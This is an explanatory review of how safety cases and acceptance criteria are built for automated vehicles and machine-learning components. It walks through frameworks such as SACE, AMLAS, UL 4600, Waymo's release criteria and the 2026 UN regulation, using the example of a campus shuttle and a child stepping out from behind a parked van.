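Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets every one of a set of safety constraints, so a large gain on one constraint cannot make up for failing another. A constraint is a limit that stakeholders set on risk or on some other aspect of the system. The constraints can include a positive risk balance, limits on the risk to particular groups, and requirements to obey the law.

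They argue that courts judge the particular case, so a company whose car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian should not escape blame because its fleet has a good average safety record. Someone who has saved 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also want crash statistics to include collisions that were another driver's fault, since a car that brakes for no reason can cause many rear-end crashes without being legally to blame for any.

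Constraints can lead to more deaths in particular cases. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car facing an unavoidable crash should not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this may not minimise deaths, but defend it as a simple rule to use until people agree on a better one.

Nolte and colleagues object that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough if "harm" includes damage to things people value, such as mobility. But a wider definition of harm would not by itself protect the pedestrians, because a developer could still offset their deaths against the other lives saved. A more serious danger is that constraints can be impossible to meet, as Nolte and colleagues' review of German law shows. One German provision requires automated vehicles neither to impair traffic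 flow nor to endanger anyone, but a vehicle that took no risks would hardly move.

Constraints therefore need thresholds. For the shuttle, the top claim might become:

```
CLAIM 0  For as long as it is in service, the shuttle
   a  causes less harm than a careful driver would
      in the same vehicle;
   b  exposes nobody, including staff beside the route,
      to a risk of death above 2.5 in a million per year;
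   c  puts no group at higher risk than the old bus did;
   d  obeys traffic law;
   e  delays no emergency vehicle by more than one minute.
Any further reduction in risk would cost far more
than it is worth.
```

Part (e) can conflict with keeping the shuttle still after a collision. The operator must either decide which takes priority or station somebody close enough to check under the shuttle within a minute.

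### The case for saving the most lives

Rejecting the cars in the example would lead to 50 more deaths every year. If the developer needed three years to fix the pedestrian problem, waiting would save 60 pedestrians but lead to 210 other deaths. Those 210 people also have a claim to protection, and it is hard to tell their families that they died for the sake of fairness. Koopman and Widen report that Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for introducing automated cars once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, because more people die with any delay.

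Aviation offers some support for this view. Junietz and colleagues describe Airbus data in which each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. A strict GAMAB test in the first year would have grounded these aircraft. However, pilots supervised the aircraft's automation, and the early risk fell mainly on passengers, who also benefited from flying, whereas pedestrians would bear much of the early risk from automated cars.

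The argument is strongest when the only choice is between accepting the cars everywhere and rejecting them everywhere, which is rare. Suppose that all the pedestrian deaths happen in towns, where deaths among everyone else fall only from 20 to 5. Automated cars then cause 45 deaths a year in towns, compared with 40 for human drivers. If the region allows them only outside towns, the total falls from 50 to 45, and no additional pedestrians die. Here the constraint saves lives by drawing attention to where the new system is worse.

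The argument also depends on regulators knowing how many lives the system will save. They can't measure that before release, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update can eliminate a positive risk balance.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call the choice between counting lives and judging conduct a "false choice". They argue that a developer needs to measure total harm and also show that the system behaves acceptably in single events. Waymo therefore assesses collisions with pedestrians and cyclists separately as well as in the total. This is sensible advice about what to measure, but it doesn't settle what to do when the measures conflict. Waymo gives none of its release criteria formal priority, so outsiders can't tell from the criteria whether it would release the cars in the example.

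The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) suggests that the top claim should describe safe driving behaviour, with statistics as supporting evidence. It gives the example of a system that is more likely to hit motorway construction workers. These collisions would barely affect the average, because most stretches of motorway have no workers, but courts and the public would probably not tolerate them.

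### Responsibility when nobody is driving

If a bus driver runs a red light and injures someone, people can blame the driver, who controlled the bus and knew what might happen. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats control and knowledge as necessary conditions for moral responsibility. The developers of a learned component may not have intended its decision or been able to foresee it, which leaves what the paper calls a responsibility gap. But negligent ignorance is no excuse, so Uber would find it hard to defend software that did not account for pedestrians away from crossings.

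Replacing a human driver with software can also make it harder for victims to get compensation. Under English law, a bus company is normally liable for its driver's negligence even if the company did nothing wrong. Software is not a legal person and can't be negligent, so the company would no longer be liable in this way. The victim would have to prove that the operator was at fault or that the product was defective, which is difficult if the machine's behaviour changed after it was sold. Burton and colleagues point out that this rewards companies for replacing employees with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. They propose that the law treat the machine as a person solely to make its user liable. In 2018, the UK dealt with the problem for automated road vehicles by making insurers liable, but that law doesn't cover other autonomous systems.

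*What's my role?* (2024) warns that human operators who compensate for uncertain AI behaviour can end up taking the blame for outputs they did not create. Suppose a remote assistant allows the shuttle to move after checking a camera that can't see underneath it. The assistant may be blamed for that decision, even though the designers chose the camera. Burton and colleagues recommend that the safety case set out who is responsible for what. For the shuttle, it should also include evidence that the assistant has the view, time and authority to do the job.

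Somebody must also justify the choice between competing values. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts an ethics assurance argument, based on work by Porter and others, above the safety argument for the system. The ethics argument covers how the developer balanced safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and why the people affected, or their representatives, accept the result. In the example, the developer would need evidence that somebody who could speak for pedestrians knew about the 20 additional deaths and agreed to them.

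Burton and colleagues suggest reaching such judgements through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A group judges particular cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, then compares these judgements with its general principles and revises either until they fit. This can expose a disagreement before the car is on the road. But a group of engineers and lawyers could reach a consistent view that pedestrians would reject, so who belongs to the group matters as much as the method.

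### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making the roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, contains a draft of these principles and was open until 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The British insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026), says the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

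This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers would have caused only 45 deaths in the example, the cars that caused 50 would not meet the standard, even though that is half the current total. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody has defined one and it could delay the safety benefits. It also wants to stay in line with a planned UN regulation.

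The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within the vehicle's design limits. It sets no numerical target. The government expects too little automated driving in Britain to produce statistically significant results in the near future. Crash figures would also come too late for a decision about release, whereas examiners can assess behaviour beforehand. However, the draft assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. A human learner who drives well for an hour will almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, but a machine that drives equally well may not. The tests therefore have to include many situations that an ordinary driving test can leave out.

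Under Principle 6, on fairness, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", and it only requires the minister to have "particular regard" to the principles, so failing one need not rule out approval. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without them, the developer in the example could argue that 20 more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 70 other lives saved.

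## Frameworks that argue safety for the whole system

Once developers have an acceptance criterion, they need to connect it to their proofs, tests and crash records. Several groups have published frameworks for this. Some frameworks describe a process, some provide an outline argument with blanks to fill in, and some list topics that the argument must cover.

### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a delivery van parks just before the campus shuttle's crossing, and a child steps out from behind it when the shuttle is 4 metres away. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.8 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the child at about 17 km/h. The shuttle's original argument doesn't cover this case. It relies on the shuttle detecting a person at least 12 metres away, which the camera can do only when its view is clear.

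SACE, the University of York's process for whole systems, would give developers several chances to find the gap. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into eight stages, each of which produces one part of the argument. A discovery at a late stage can send developers back to an earlier one.

Developers begin with the operating context. They state what the system will do by itself, describe its operating domain and list the scenarios it will meet there. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a shuttle operating among pedestrians, and treat children and adults as separate elements of the domain because the differences between them affect safety. The description should also include parked vans, although they have nothing to do with the shuttle's task. Analysts will overlook such things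 if the description has too little detail, but will face more combinations than they can analyse if it has too much.

In the next stage, analysts look for hazardous scenarios. They take each decision the shuttle makes and compare the real situation with what the shuttle assumes:

| Is a child about to step out? | Does the shuttle allow for a hidden person? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
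| Yes | Yes | Slow to 10 km/h | Stops in time |
| Yes | Yes | Stay at 20 km/h | Hits the child |
| Yes | No | Stay at 20 km/h | Hits the child |
| No | Yes | Slow to 10 km/h | Loses a few seconds |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Blocks the road |
| No | No | Stay at 20 km/h | Safe |

The two collisions count as one hazardous scenario: the shuttle approaches the crossing, a child is behind a parked van, and the shuttle keeps its speed. The description omits the shuttle's assumption because a wrong assumption is only one possible cause.

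The safe operating concept then sets out how the shuttle must behave to prevent the collision. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a fixed sentence structure to avoid ambiguity, and want the requirements to describe behaviour that an outsider could observe:

```
While passing a parked vehicle, the shuttle shall
travel at no more than 10 km/h.

When a person enters its path, the shuttle shall
start braking within 0.5 seconds.
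```

At 10 km/h the shuttle stops in 2.7 metres, or 3.3 metres with its weaker braking in sleet. If a child steps out only 2 metres ahead, the shuttle would still hit the child at about 7 km/h, so this remaining risk must count towards the total that the acceptance criterion limits. The concept can also include a reduced operating domain for use after a failure. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed, using only its short-range sensors.

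Developers next divide each requirement among the parts of the shuttle:

```
Pass parked vehicles at no more than 10 km/h
  Sensing    detect parked vehicles at least 15 m ahead
  Planning   start slowing as soon as sensing reports one
  Brakes     slow the shuttle by at least 1 m/s²

Start braking within 0.5 s of a person entering the path
  Sensing    report the person within 0.3 s
  Planning   order full braking within 0.1 s
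  Brakes     respond within 0.1 s
```

The numbers add up, but the requirements leave out some of the original intent. A hedge or a large bin can hide a child just as a van can, but none of these requirements mentions hedges or bins. Developers therefore have to justify each step of the breakdown, not just list which requirement came from which.

At the design stage, the team explains how the shuttle handles unexpected events and broken parts, for instance by combining a camera with a lidar and adding a run-time monitor. The team then examines how the chosen design could fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle whose cameras measure the distance to the footpath poorly in bright, low sun, so that it drives too close to the edge, which would leave even less room for a child who steps out. The team may respond with a new design, a new requirement or a restriction on operation,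 and it repeats the analysis after any design change.

A separate stage covers operation outside the domain. The shuttle's domain assumes daylight, so it must detect dusk before its camera becomes unreliable. A light sensor could serve as a stand-in, with a safety margin and a delay to keep the shuttle from switching back and forth with every passing cloud. Handing control to a person would not help the child. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which human drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and the shuttle covers nearly 100 metres in that time even at 10 km/h. It must therefore park itself, and it must not park beside the crossing, where it could hide children from other traffic as the van did.

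In the last stage, developers choose a combination of tests, simulation and formal proof, and explain why it is enough. The whole argument about the child then looks like this:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating context | The description includes children and parked vans | Review by people who know the route; recordings | Something that neither the reviewers nor the recordings include |
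| Hazardous scenarios | Analysts found the dangerous decisions | Decision tables; independent review | A decision nobody listed |
| Safe operating concept | 10 km/h is slow enough | Calculation of stopping distance | Children may step out closer than assumed |
| Requirements | The parts together do what the shuttle must do | Written justification for each step | Hedges and bins |
| Design | One bad sensor reading does not hide the child | Design review | Camera and lidar may fail together |
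| Hazardous failures | Low sun does not bring the shuttle too close to the edge | Failure analysis; tests in low sun | A failure nobody thought of |
| Outside the domain | The shuttle parks safely before dark | Trials at dusk | Gradual changes, such as a dirty light sensor |
| Verification | The shuttle meets its requirements | Track tests with a child-sized dummy; simulation; proof of the speed rule | Real children may move differently |

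Much of this evidence consists of reports that a review took place. Such reports reasonably support the argument template's claim about the design, but they are much weaker support for its claim that analysts have found every hazardous scenario.

SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, deals with one system at a time and contains no activity for attacks.

### From the shuttle to its camera

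In the example, the component that detects people is a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes York's companion method for learned components. The method has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, managing its data, training it, verifying it and installing it in the system.

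Developers start with the component's role because the same mistake can be harmless in one system and fatal in another. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a road sign detector. The detector might miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one, or apply a sign meant for an exit lane to the main carriageway, where an abrupt stop could cause a crash. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

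For the child, the requirement might change as follows, assuming a camera that takes ten images a second:

```
Shuttle     Start braking within 0.5 s of a person
            entering the path
Component   Report the person within 0.3 s
Model       Within three images, find at least 999 of
            every 1,000 children who step out;
            do so in rain, shadow and low sun
Data        Children of every height seen on the route,
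            walking and running, partly hidden by vehicles,
            in each kind of weather and light
```

In the step from component to model, engineers turn a statement about the world into one they can measure on images. The step to data matters just as much, since the network learns what a child looks like only from examples. Developers who follow AMLAS argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They also set aside verification data that have no influence on training.

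Balance is hard to achieve in this case. To support the figure of 999 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need to test about 3,000 recordings of children stepping out and find no misses. If such children make up one in 500 pedestrians on campus, the team would have to record about 1.5 million pedestrians. It could stage the scenes instead, but would then need to show that children who step out on cue look and move like children who step out unprompted.

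A safety requirement can also change how developers train a model. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose are dangerous, and the system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the system information about the previous dose. The share then fell to 8%, which is still almost three times the clinicians' rate, so the developers would have to justify the difference in the safety case or add another safeguard.

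The operating domain can even determine which model is best. Habli and colleagues report another test in which adding haze to images changed which of several classifiers was most accurate. A team that chose its model using clear images might therefore pick the wrong one for a foggy route.

AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before release. SASWG maps its objectives to those of AMLAS and adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), it guides developers in building a structured argument throughout the life of the system. Loba and colleagues warn against leaving the argument until the end, because developers then tend to build it around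 whatever evidence they already have.

### Driving systems without a separate perception part

The breakdown above requires a component that lists the people it detects. Some newer driving systems don't have one because developers train a single network end to end to turn camera images directly into a path or driving commands. The network never outputs a list of detected objects, so nobody can count how many children it failed to detect.

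Engineers can still observe whether the vehicle slows down, but this is harder to interpret. If it slows beside a van with a child hidden behind it, it may have learned to expect hidden people, or it may have reacted to the zebra stripes, in which case it would fail on a street without a marked crossing. Engineers could find out by varying one feature at a time, for example by removing the stripes in simulation. They could also test the whole vehicle against the top requirement, but that would take more work than testing each part separately.

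*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument templates for vision-language-action (VLA) systems, a related type that takes instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. The paper applies the templates to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator and comments on what it is doing.

Their argument covers the behavior of the whole system. They list five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and examine nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and speeding up. One template supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car could satisfy the first claim by refusing every instruction. Whether an instruction is dangerous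 depends on the situation. For example, "go faster" is harmless on an empty road but could kill a child hidden behind a van.

This addresses a hazard that older frameworks hardly covered, but it leaves the perception problem open. One of the five functions is processing camera information properly, and an argument over functions doesn't show how to test whether SimLingo does this when there is no perception output to check. The system's running commentary can substitute for that output only if somebody shows that it reflects what caused the driving. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty to future work, and their top claim applies only in the simulator.

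Developers could restore some of the missing evidence by adding an independent pedestrian detector as a run-time monitor. AMLAS would then apply to the monitor.

### What UL 4600 makes a developer address

UL 4600 prescribes no particular design or test. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe its content as prompts of the form "Have you considered this?" Their company, Edge Case Research, helped to write the standard and sells tools for applying it, so they have an interest in its success. The prompts are most useful for topics that engineers tend to leave to someone else. For the shuttle, they might lead to questions like these:

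| Topic | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People other than drivers | Does it detect small children and wheelchair users as reliably as adults? | Separate detection rates for each group |
| Maintenance | Does anyone realign the camera after replacing the windscreen? | Calibration records and a check before each shift |
| Security | Could an intruder raise the 10 km/h limit? | Attempted break-ins; checks that software updates are genuine |
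| Supply chain | Do new brake pads perform like the old ones? | Supplier's guarantee and repeated brake tests |
| Remote staff | Can an assistant see a child close to the bumper? | Trials with the actual screens and cameras |

A safety argument must cover maintenance because test results apply only to a vehicle in the condition in which it was tested. If the camera points slightly upwards after a repair, the detection tests no longer apply, and a small child may fall outside the picture. Wagner and Carlan treat preventive maintenance as one of several operational controls, along with restrictions such as keeping vehicles away from school zones. The shuttle's operator could ban parking beside the crossing, which would be cheaper than improving the camera, but the argument would then depend on delivery drivers obeying the ban.

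A safety argument needs separate evidence about remote staff and on-board operators. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people can react slowly, pay poor attention and lose skills they seldom practise. They may also override a safe action because they don't understand it, or be unsure whether they or the machine is in charge. An argument that relies on a remote assistant should therefore include trials in which the assistant has been idle for hours.

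Security affects nearly every other claim, because brake tests and detection rates are weak evidence if somebody can alter the software afterwards. UL 4600 requires only a security plan, and Wagner and Carlan had not yet added security to their framework. A framework for vehicle trials from the British organisation Zenzic makes security one of its three main lines of argument.

A safety case can also depend on other companies in the supply chain. The company that writes the driving software often doesn't make the vehicle, so Wagner and Carlan recommend an explicit interface between the two companies' safety cases. For example, the vehicle maker might guarantee braking of 3 m/s² on a dry road, and the software company would state that it relies on this figure. If the vehicle maker changes the brakes, both companies can find the claims they need to recheck.

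Safety arguments can also cover the organisation itself. Wagner and Carlan report that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan at the time of the Tempe crash, that it later became the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, and that their company reviewed its framework. Aurora, which took over the division, makes five main claims, one of which is that the enterprise is trustworthy.

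UL 4600 requires independent assessment but does not specify how safe a system must be. Two operators could both follow the standard even if one accepted a death every 200 years and the other a death every 20 years.

### Indicators that reopen the case

A safety performance indicator is a measurement, taken during operation, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Wagner and Carlan distinguish it from ordinary evidence, which developers mostly collect before an assessment to support a claim. The indicator's purpose is to detect that the claim may be false.

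Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations, measure harm or something close to it. They relate to claims near the top of the argument, and it takes a long time to draw clear conclusions from them. Leading indicators, such as sensor failures and missed detections, relate to claims further down and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Developers have to assume how well leading indicators predict harm, and should keep checking that assumption against events.

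Suppose the shuttle's argument assumes that children step out less than 4 metres ahead about twice a month. One month, the operator counts seven. If the assumption were true, the chance of seven or more would be only about 0.5%, so the operator should re-examine the argument. The cause might be a new nursery beside the route. The speed limit of 10 km/h may still be adequate, but the operator has to have the risk recalculated, and the shuttle may need to run more slowly in the meantime. Wagner and Carlan think a violated indicator should lead to a response, which could mean taking the whole fleet off the road until engineers find the cause.

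The operator also has to decide how sensitive the indicators should be. If each of 50 indicators has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm every month, there will be a false alarm about every four months. Staff who get used to false alarms may dismiss the alarm about the nursery. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that balancing safety against keeping vehicles in service remains difficult. They also note that at release there is too little data for much confidence in the indicators, even when all of them look good.

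The shuttle's log leaves out any child the shuttle failed to detect, so the operator also needs a separate count, for example from a fixed camera at the crossing.

### Extending the argument to general-purpose AI

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by Habli and colleagues, connects York's methods. Its ethics argument covers who bears the risks and who benefits. Below that, it uses SACE for the system and AMLAS for models trained for one purpose. It adds a separate argument for general-purpose models, such as large language models, whose developers don't know where people will use them.

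A safety argument for the whole system includes the organisation around the machine. In intensive care, standard procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug by infusion, but in an emergency they may start on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An AI system that always required a written prescription first could delay treatment, even though it followed the procedure. Developers learn about such exceptions only by studying how people actually work.

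For general-purpose models, developers argue for each dangerous capability that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Such an argument might show that a model won't help anyone build a weapon, but it wouldn't cover the risk of the shuttle hitting a child who steps out from behind a van. If the shuttle's operator used the same model to interpret passengers' requests, the operator would need a further argument about that use.

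*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than with conventional components. People discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and often have no agreed right answer to test against. The supplier may also update the model without telling the system's owner. The shuttle's operator could insist on a fixed version and repeat the tests before each change, or make sure the model can't influence speed. The second option is easier to defend because the evidence about braking then doesn't depend on the model.

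Habli and colleagues described safety arguments for the most capable models as being at an early stage and still without independent scrutiny.

### What each framework covers

The table shows which of the eight classes of hazard each framework addresses. A "yes" means that the framework includes steps developers can take against the hazard, though those steps may not be enough.

| Hazard class | SACE | AMLAS | UL 4600 | BIG |
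|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Yes, at each level of the design | No, left to the system's argument | Yes | Yes, through SACE |
| Functional insufficiencies | Yes | Yes, its main subject | Yes | Yes, through SACE and AMLAS |
| Misuse | Partly, as interactions with people | No | Yes, including foreseeable abuse | Partly, including over-reliance on AI |
| Attack | No | Barely | Partly | Partly, mainly for general-purpose models |
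| Leaving the operating domain | Yes, with its own stage | Partly, through checks on assumptions | Yes | Yes, through SACE |
| Operation and maintenance | Partly, mainly handover to people | No | Yes | Partly, including staffing |
| Harm to others without a crash | Partly, such as blocking the way | Only if a system requirement covers it | Partly | Yes, through the ethics argument |
| Change over time | No, stops before service | Partly | Yes, through indicators | Partly, calls for updates |

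SACE and UL 4600 complement each other well. SACE would lead a developer from the van to a speed limit of 10 km/h, which UL 4600's prompts alone would not do. UL 4600's indicators would show that a new nursery had changed the risk, a kind of change that SACE leaves others to detect. The four frameworks cover attacks least well, so a developer who used all of them would still need a security standard and someone to connect its results to the safety claims.

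### Trials and what they left unsupported

The fullest published trial of AMLAS covers a single component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it. They released the system and its safety case publicly so others can check the work.

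AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, so the safety case was large even though the operating domain was deliberately tiny. Borg and colleagues tested the network on images and also tested whether the whole simulated car braked. They concluded that their evidence was sufficient for SMIRK's learned component. This conclusion doesn't extend to real cameras or streets, and their case doesn't cover security.

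They also found that simulated images are particularly weak as examples of things that are not pedestrians, because a simulator lacks the posters, statues and coats on hangers found on real streets unless somebody adds them. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how often SMIRK would brake unnecessarily outside the simulator. The formula for choosing between trained models also turned out to involve important safety trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra pedestrian detected. The team had to agree on these before choosing a model.

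A satellite system for detecting wildfires is an example of the methods applied outside driving. A neural network on the satellite looks for fires and alerts a ground station. Habli and colleagues report that the system must detect 95% of active fires in the images, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current service's average of 52 a month. These requirements are much easier to test than "stop for anyone on the crossing". But the 95% target treats all fires equally, so a system could meet it and still miss the few that threaten a town.

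UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) describes work to align the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS, with stricter requirements when people supervise the systems less closely. Yu and colleagues mention other safety cases for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts where road users will go, and for a learned component of a Quanser autonomous vehicle.

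These trials mostly cover components, and there is much less evidence for the whole-system methods. SACE's examples are short illustrations, and its July 2026 version still refers to planned case studies. When Wagner and Carlan published their framework, they still planned to apply it to particular vehicles. The shuttle's operator could therefore copy the structure of these arguments, but would have to find out on the campus whether following them keeps a child safe.

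## What developers and regulators require before and after release

Few developers have tried the published frameworks on a whole system, but companies already release driverless vehicles and governments approve them. Their procedures show what evidence they require in practice, and those published in detail cover road vehicles. Waymo has described its release process at length, and in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles.

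### Waymo's three layers of hazard

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the hazards of Waymo's robotaxi service into three layers. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as driving too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from circumstances around the vehicle, such as badly secured cargo or an intruder getting in.

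The third layer contains every hazard that doesn't fit into the first two, so the layers cover all hazards by definition. Dividing hazards this way helps a large company split up the work, but it doesn't reveal hazards that nobody has thought of. Favarò and colleagues list among their assumptions that developers can identify a "sufficiently exhaustive" set of hazards.

The remedy for a hazard can belong to any layer. For the child behind the van, a higher camera would be an architectural remedy, the 10 km/h limit a behavioural one and the parking ban an operational one. Waymo's examples include sensor-cleaning systems, lower speeds where something blocks the view, and pre-drive checklists.

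For behavioural hazards, Waymo also records which situations each test covers. It distinguishes tests by how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, and whether the system was working normally. It also separates obeying the law from avoiding conflicts and collisions, and single events from averages. These records can expose gaps in testing. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests use conflicts that other road users start, so they would provide little evidence about a danger that the car creates itself, as Cruise's robotaxi did when it pulled over with a woman underneath.

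### Twelve criteria for a release

Waymo published its release criteria in 2025. The table groups them by what they measure, based on the descriptions by Favarò and colleagues.

| What it measures | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | System safety | Hazard analyses are finished, and engineers have verified the resulting requirements |
| | Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
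| | Verification and validation | Requirements have passed their checks, or staff have assessed the risk of those that haven't |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well the car copes with conflicts that others start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing |
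| | Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could injure someone badly, and performance in them |
| Known problems and service | Conservative severity estimates | Staff have dealt with every relevant bug, judged by its worst plausible harm |
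| | Risk management | Staff review the larger remaining risks and resolve them on time |
| | Field safety | Staff watch for new risks and can suspend the service |

The benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This benchmark is harder to beat than the average driver. The high-severity criterion also includes how often engineers discover new dangerous scenarios, similar to how Good-Turing estimation uses the rate of new kinds of events.

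Waymo's criteria allow a release with open issues. Staff assess the risk of each requirement that hasn't passed verification. Any risk above "very low" needs review, approval and a deadline, and staff track it until they resolve it. A developer that waited until it had no open issues might never release anything, but this approach relies on staff correctly estimating how dangerous the open issues are.

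The company acknowledges that the criteria also have limits. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and say that adding up the risks from all sources in one figure "is not currently achievable". Managers therefore combine the twelve results by judgement, which makes it hard to compare a release with a numerical limit on total risk, such as MEM. The criteria are also not meant to be sufficient by themselves, because they depend on processes, staff and tools that the paper doesn't describe.

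The school bus failures show why the missing targets matter. Waymo's criteria include obeying traffic law, yet its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in 2025. The cars may have met a target that was too weak, the prediction may have been wrong, or the scenarios may have contained too few buses. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

### Three levels of approval and a limited fleet

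Approval of a new release at Waymo passes through three levels. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets and makes the final decision on the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower one after a disappointing result.

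The board decides whether and how to deploy a release. It can exclude a new condition, such as denser fog, from the operating domain. It can introduce the software in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain.

Introducing software in stages limits the harm from a mistake, but it also limits what the developer learns. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and an update contains a flaw that causes one extra crash every 100,000 miles:

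| Share of the fleet with the update | Miles in the first week | Expected extra crashes | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 million | 40 | Practically zero |
| 5% | 200,000 | 2 | 14% |

If 5% of the fleet completed the first week without any such crash, the 3/n bound would rule out only flaws that cause a crash more often than once in about 67,000 miles. Rarer flaws would reach the whole fleet unless the simulations or the close calls revealed them. A mileage cap reduces the number of people the fleet is likely to hurt, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars.

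At Waymo, a team independent of the engineers writes the safety case describing their methods, and another internal reviewer checks it. The company also assesses the credibility of both the arguments and the evidence, so everyone involved works for Waymo. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says there is no consensus on how companies should determine that a vehicle is ready, and presents the publication of the company's criteria as a model for the industry.

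Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. The five main claims are that Aurora's vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. These claims cover the whole enterprise, whereas Waymo's criteria are used to decide on a single release. The difference matters most for the claim of trustworthiness, which Uber could hardly have supported at the time of the Tempe crash because it had no safety department. Waymo treats good safety management as a precondition for using its criteria and keeps further evidence about its processes in the safety case.

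### What the UN regulation asks for

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving under different treaties, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith describe in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the US, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to turn the template into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

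Both texts have the same technical basis. The table combines Inside Global Tech's account of the drafts with UN News's summary of the adopted rules in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety case | Set out claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human |
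| Safety management system | Run audited processes that cover the system's whole life |
| Test credibility | Show that test environments, including simulators, meet strict criteria for credibility |
| In-service monitoring | Track performance on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities |
| Data recording | Fit a device that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight |

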